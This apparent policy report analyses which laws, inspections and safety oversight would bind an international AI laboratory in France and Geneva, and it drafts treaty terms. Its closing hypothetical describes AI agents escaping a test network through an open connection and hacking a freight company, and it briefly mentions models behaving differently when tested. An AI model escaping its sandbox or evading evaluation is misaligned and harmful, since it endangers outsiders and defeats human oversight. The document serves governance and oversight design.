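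EFAI is a non-profit project with €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it expects to start work in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion in initial funding. Seven parliaments are very unlikely to ratify a treaty by then, so EFAI will probably begin under national or EU law. If it becomes a company or foundation under national law, regulators can inspect and fine it like any other laboratory. If a developer were instead created by treaty, the treaty would need clauses allowing the same inspections and fines.

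### What the proposals leave out

*Building CERN for AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is the most detailed European plan. It proposes a laboratory that would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centers. The laboratory would license its closed models to trusted companies, and its first members could include Britain, Switzerland and Canada as well as EU countries.

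CFG had an advocacy group, The Good Lobby, compare six legal models, from CERN's treaty to a Belgian non-profit research center. The best fit was a joint undertaking, a body that the EU sets up by regulation to run a research program. CFG objects to a treaty body mainly because it would take too long to create. The comparison covered seven requirements (flexible hiring, mixed funding, commercial work, shared benefits, public control, non-EU members and speed) but not which local law would apply.

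A joint undertaking settles much of that question by default. It is an EU body, so the AI Act and the EU's data rules for its own institutions cover it, and the Court of Justice can hear claims against it. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers, has a founding regulation that applies the law of its seat to fill any gaps. But EuroHPC is also covered by the EU's protocol on privileges and immunities, which makes EU premises inviolable, so a fire inspector would need consent to enter. CFG's preferred form therefore also needs a clause on inspections.

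CFG's case on speed and hiring is weaker than it looks. CFG notes that EuroHPC was operating 10 months after the Commission proposed it, but the Commission ran it for almost two more years, until September 2020. In 2023 EuroHPC hired only 21 people, bringing its staff to 36. CFG says EuroHPC chose its restrictive hiring conditions, but EuroHPC's founding regulation puts employees under the EU's staff rules. CFG wants RAISE, an EU program for AI in science, to have the same legal form so that it can pay competitive wages, but RAISE would need a different staff clause from the start to do so.

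Hoos and Irgens, two leaders of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, want a treaty body. They argue that CERN succeeded because no company, single country or outside body such as the Commission controlled it, and because its treaty secured funding for decades. Independence from the Commission also matters for supervision, because at a joint undertaking the Commission would both help govern the developer and enforce the AI Act against its models. A treaty body avoids that conflict, but someone else must then supervise it. The six reasons Hoos and Irgens give for CERN's success don't include its safety arrangements with France and Switzerland.

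Chatham House, a London think tank, says that CERN's privileges and immunities protect it from political pressure, and that a similar body for AI could not replace national and local regulation. Both points are sensible, but Chatham House doesn't address whether that regulation would bind the body itself.

Proposals for a global project have the same gap. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single laboratory, in a neutral location such as Singapore, with a worldwide monopoly on the most advanced AI. Countries would monitor and audit large training runs elsewhere and ban the largest. The paper has no clause on local law, immunity or outside supervision for MAGIC. *Taking control* (2023) adds closed facilities, an isolated network and security clearances.

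MAGIC would still need local law to protect its secrets. Non-compete clauses would bind its scientists after they left, and they would risk imprisonment for leaks. Only a state could imprison them, because an international organization has no criminal courts or prisons. Article 194 of the Euratom Treaty offers a model, obliging each member state to treat a leak of Euratom secrets as a leak of its own.

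Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty, though its author calls it work in progress. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) The United States would host half of the computing power, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches at the data centers. Setting the safety policy would take a two-thirds vote. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders together 15 percent, so if votes matched equity, the founders would have 67 percent, barely enough to pass a policy on their own.

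The draft in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) has no clause on applicable law or immunity, although the treaty of Intelsat, the satellite organization that inspired it, dealt with immunities. It mentions local rules only once, to suggest that governments could speed up construction by waiving environmental restrictions. The project would hire a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic to develop the AI. That company would have no immunity of its own, so California could try to apply SB 53 to it whatever immunity the treaty gave the organization.

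### Four designs compared

A founding agreement can require the developer to follow named local laws, as the ITER agreement does. It can let the developer write rules that outside authorities recognize as equivalent, as CERN does for radiation. Or it can leave everything to internal rules. The founders can also create the developer under EU or national law instead of by treaty.

| | Named local laws | Recognized rules | Internal rules alone | EU or national body |
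|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Good on buildings, thin on advanced models | The developer writes and outsiders check | The developer's own | The same regulators as for companies |
| Speed | Slow where work needs a permit first | Depends on the deadline for recognition | Fastest | Quick to found, then ordinary permits |
| Secrecy | The host's inspectors see the site | A few agreed examiners see it | No outsider has to see it | Regulators and courts can ask for documents |
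| Equal treatment of members | The host's law binds everyone | Several members can share the examination | As equal as the votes | Outside members follow laws they can't vote on |
| Outside control | Strong if officials can enter | Real, but weak without a penalty for refusal | None | Strong, with courts as well |

The best argument for **named local laws** is that people living next to a data center get the same protection as anyone else, from inspectors who already know the work, and the rules improve whenever the law does. The best argument against them is that one member regulates a project that belongs to all of them. A host could use inspections to slow a rival's research or learn from it. The rules may also fit badly. ITER needed 13 months to get its vacuum vessel out of the pressure-equipment rules, and an AI developer could train several generations of models in that time. Signs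 of failure would be a growing list of exemption requests, or inspection findings that reached the host government before the other members.

**Recognized rules** are written by the people who understand a model, and someone else decides whether they are good enough. No single member's law has to prevail. But the agreement may, as at CERN, set no consequence if the examiner refuses to recognize the rules. An examiner who depends on the developer for information may also stop asking hard questions. Warning signs would be examiners approving rules without a single objection, or installations running for years while recognition is pending.

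With **internal rules alone**, the developer can change a safeguard as soon as it finds a flaw, and no government outside the project sees its secrets. This design suits founders who fear theft more than accidents. But the people who want a training run to go ahead also decide whether it is safe. The UN judged its own fire safety adequate for decades before city inspectors found more than 800 violations. Failure is also hardest to see under this design. Outsiders might notice safety staff resigning or the same correction being postponed in successive annual reports, but they could easily learn nothing until an accident.

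A **body under EU or national law** is subject to regulators and courts without a special treaty, which makes it the safest choice if the founders can't agree on anything else. But it disadvantages members from outside that jurisdiction. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI facility projects open to foreign participants* that foreign investors may take part in the EU's planned AI gigafactories, which are very large computing sites, only if Europeans hold the majority. EuroHPC is due to develop these sites under an amendment that EU ministers discussed in December 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025). The EU opened a call for seven of them in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Canada might accept such terms for renting computers but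 not for a laboratory that trains the most powerful models. The arrangement would be failing if partners sent money but kept their best researchers and data at home.

### Whether recognition works for model safety

Recognition works at CERN partly because the French and Swiss authorities can check radiation doses. Doses have an agreed unit and legal limits, and laboratories can calibrate their instruments against each other.

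The one widely used number for AI models is the amount of training computation. It measures a model's size, much as beam energy measures an accelerator's power, and is only a rough guide to the harm the model could do. There is no agreed limit on how much a model may help someone make a biological weapon.

Measuring that help is difficult too. Two competent teams can test the same model and disagree because they used different prompts or tools, or because one had an extra month. A third team may find a dangerous ability that both missed. Some models also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring radiation with a dosimeter. Chatham House points out that some risks appear only once people deploy a particular application, so even a perfect laboratory test would miss them.

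An examiner also needs a standard to compare the rules with. In the EU, Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act could serve as that standard, but a Swiss official asked to judge equivalence would have no Swiss rules to use.

Existing standards fill part of the gap. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organization, and ISO/IEC 27001 is one for information security. Outside firms certify companies against both, but neither limits how dangerous a model may be. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working mainly on high-risk systems, and their delays were one reason the EU postponed its rules for those systems. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to what an examiner would need. A company that signs it must define the levels of risk it will accept and test its models against them. But the company chooses those levels,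 and an examiner has no national limit to compare them with, as there is for radiation doses at CERN.

The possible examiners are the small evaluation unit at the Commission's AI Office, government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and private groups such as METR and Apollo Research. They are skilled at testing, but no settled system accredits them, so for now a treaty would have to name its own examiners. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission were still calling for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body.

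Recognition works well for some parts of model safety. An outside team can check whether copying the model's weights requires two people's approval, whether the logs are complete, and whether the off switch stops every job within five minutes. For dangerous abilities, the team can only judge whether the developer has made a convincing case for one model under stated conditions. Each model therefore needs a separate decision, like ITER's hold point. The decision should expire, because a good case may be out of date within a year if someone finds a better way to use the same model.

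### A 100-megawatt site in France with staff in Geneva

Suppose the founders build a 100-megawatt training site in France and put most of the researchers in Geneva. If every chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the site can run about 70,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 design that performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, the site would carry out:

70,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 2.8 × 10^19 operations per second

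It would pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations in about four days, and the 10^26 threshold in California's and New York's laws in about six weeks. Newer chips would reach both sooner. The agreement therefore has to cover model safety from the first day.

The physical site is more ordinary. At full load it would use 876 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, and it would need a high-voltage connection, cooling water, and backup generators with large fuel tanks. French environmental law already covers such equipment as *installations classées*, which must be registered with the prefect or have a permit. A diesel tank poses the same risks at an AI site as anywhere else, and the neighbors would have good reason to object if the organization wrote its own rules for it.

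| Field | French site | Geneva office | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire and building | French law | Swiss and Geneva law | Named local laws |
| Electricity, water, noise and fuel | French law | Swiss and Geneva law | Named local laws |
| Safety at work, for staff and contractors | French law | Swiss law | Named local laws |
| Pay, leave and dismissal of staff | Staff rules | The same staff rules | Internal rules, with an independent tribunal |
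| Other employment terms of contractors' workers | Law that binds the contractor | Law that binds the contractor | Named local laws |
| Personal data | The developer's rules | The same rules | Recognized rules, through an adequacy decision |
| Model safety | The developer's rules | The same rules | Recognized rules, plus approval of each model |

The developer could simplify the first two rows by letting a French company own and run the building. EuroHPC does something similar by placing its supercomputers with national computing centers. The company would hold the permits and could be fined. But the developer should still accept French safety law itself, because its inviolability might otherwise keep inspectors out of the part it rents.

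Staff need one set of employment terms because an engineer may work in Geneva one day and at the French site the next. They also need a tribunal to hear their complaints, because without one European courts may refuse to respect the developer's immunity when staff sue. The founders could improve on the European Patent Office by letting unions bring cases to the tribunal. Workplace safety is different because a French inspector is the right person to check a high-voltage room, whoever employs the electrician.

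An adequacy decision like the one for the patent office would cover transfers of personal data to both sites. Until the Commission adopted one, the developer would have to negotiate safeguards with each sender in the EU.

Model safety is the only field in which location is a poor basis for deciding which law applies. The model would run on French servers while people used it from Switzerland, and lawyers could argue for years over whether that was use "in the Union" under the AI Act. The agreement should impose the same safety duties wherever the people involved are located and whether or not the developer ever releases a model.

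### The terms in outline

The EU should be a party to the agreement, alongside France, Switzerland and the other members. France can't exempt the developer from the AI Act or the GDPR by itself, and it has had to wait for the Commission's permission before settling which labor law applies to CERN's contractors. An agreement that the EU concludes ranks above its ordinary laws, so this one could adapt the AI Act for the developer.

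1. *Applicable law.* French law binds the developer at the French site, and Swiss law in Geneva, in the fields listed in the table. The developer's rules govern model safety once an examination panel has recognized them. Until then, and whenever recognition lapses, Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act apply as treaty duties from the start of each training run.

2. *Inspection.* The developer consents in advance to a set number of visits each year by French and Swiss inspectors, some of them unannounced, and to any visit that follows up a fault. Only the panel examines models. It has nine members with security clearance, whom the founders appoint for a single term, and no more than two from any one country. They can test every model and read its logs on the premises but can't take away the weights.

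3. *Incident reporting.* The developer tells the panel, both host states and anyone whose computers or safety are affected within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident. A full report follows within 15 days. Each year the panel publishes the number of incidents, with a short account of each. Staff may report to the panel directly, and the developer may not punish them for it.

4. *Suspension.* The duty engineer can stop any run. The panel can suspend a run or a type of experiment for up to 30 days by a majority vote, and for longer if an arbitrator agrees. A host state can order an immediate halt if it sees serious and imminent danger to people on its territory, but must give the panel its reasons within two days.

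5. *Updating.* Changes in local law apply automatically, except for a law that singles out the developer. Recognition of the model-safety rules lasts one year. If the EU tightens its own rules, the developer has six months to match them or show that its protection is already as good.

6. *Disputes.* An arbitrator settles disputes between the developer, its members and the panel, and a suspension stays in force meanwhile. People outside the organization can take claims for injury, damage or breach of contract to binding arbitration, and the developer must carry insurance to pay them. It has no immunity for commercial sales.

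7. *Secrecy.* Each member makes it a crime to leak the developer's protected information. Reporting an incident to the panel is never a leak.

The fallback in clause 1 is meant to correct the main weakness of CERN's arrangement. If the panel refuses to recognize a rule, the developer has to meet the EU's requirements instead of carrying on as before. Some members may object that this puts EU law at the center of a project they also pay for. They could negotiate a different fallback, but the terms must include one, and few countries have written duties as complete as the EU's.

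The Court of Justice complicates clause 6 because it doesn't let outside arbitrators give binding interpretations of EU law. The agreement on Britain's withdrawal from the EU therefore requires arbitrators to refer such questions to the court and accept its answer. The developer's agreement would need the same procedure for the fallback, and non-EU members would have to accept it. They could make the procedure less important by restating the duties in an annex in the treaty's own words.

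The 24-hour deadline is stricter than most existing ones. The EU's code of practice allows five days for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach and two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. New York will allow 72 hours. A developer with its own duty engineers and only one panel to notify can reasonably report faster.

Governments would fight most over the suspension clause. Forethought's kill switches would let any founding country stop the work. This protects against one member seizing the project, but it also lets each of them threaten a shutdown to win concessions. A vote of all the members would be too slow, which is why CFG warns against governing by consensus. Having an engineer make the first decision and the panel the second limits both the delay and the risk of such threats, though a government that distrusted the panel would probably still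 want its own switch.

### A model breaks out of a test

At two in the morning, a group of AI agents is practicing on a copy of a company network at the French site. Someone has left a connection open to the real internet. The agents find a password in an old file, get out and break into the servers of a freight company in Lyon. Here is how the terms would work:

1. **First hour.** An engineer in Geneva sees the unusual traffic and stops the run. She doesn't need her manager's approval. A technician in France, who works for a contractor, disconnects the cable.

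2. **First day.** The developer tells the panel, France, Switzerland and the freight company. Nobody has to decide whether the AI Act covers a model that the developer has never released, because the duty to report comes from the treaty.

3. **Day two.** Three members of the panel arrive at the French site and read the logs. French police, who are investigating the break-in, ask for the servers. The developer's premises are inviolable and the weights are on those machines, so the police get copies of the relevant logs through the panel.

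4. **Day four.** The panel suspends all experiments with agents that can use a network. Management thinks this is far too broad and goes to the arbitrator. The experiments stay off while he considers it, but training on the isolated machines continues.

5. **Day 15.** The full report blames a rule that let two test environments share a connection. The developer rewrites the rule, and the panel's own specialists spend a week trying to get out of the new environment. They fail, and the panel lifts the suspension.

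6. **Afterward.** The freight company claims €2 million for lost business. It can't sue in Lyon, but an arbitrator applies French law on damage and the developer's insurer pays whatever he awards.

If only internal rules had applied, the company might never have learned who broke into its servers. If the developer had accepted only French law on buildings and the environment, the inspectors could have checked its fuel tanks the next morning but would have had no authority over the agents. If the developer had been a joint undertaking, the company could have sought damages in the Court of Justice, which can award them against EU bodies, but the Commission would have been investigating a laboratory it helped to run.

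The procedure starts only if someone notices the traffic and reports it. Suppose the engineer's manager tells her to call it a network fault. She can go to the panel under clause 3, but if the developer then declines to renew her contract, she may spend years before a tribunal trying to prove that it did so because of her report. The staff rules should let the tribunal keep her in her job until it decides, and should make the developer prove that it had a different reason.
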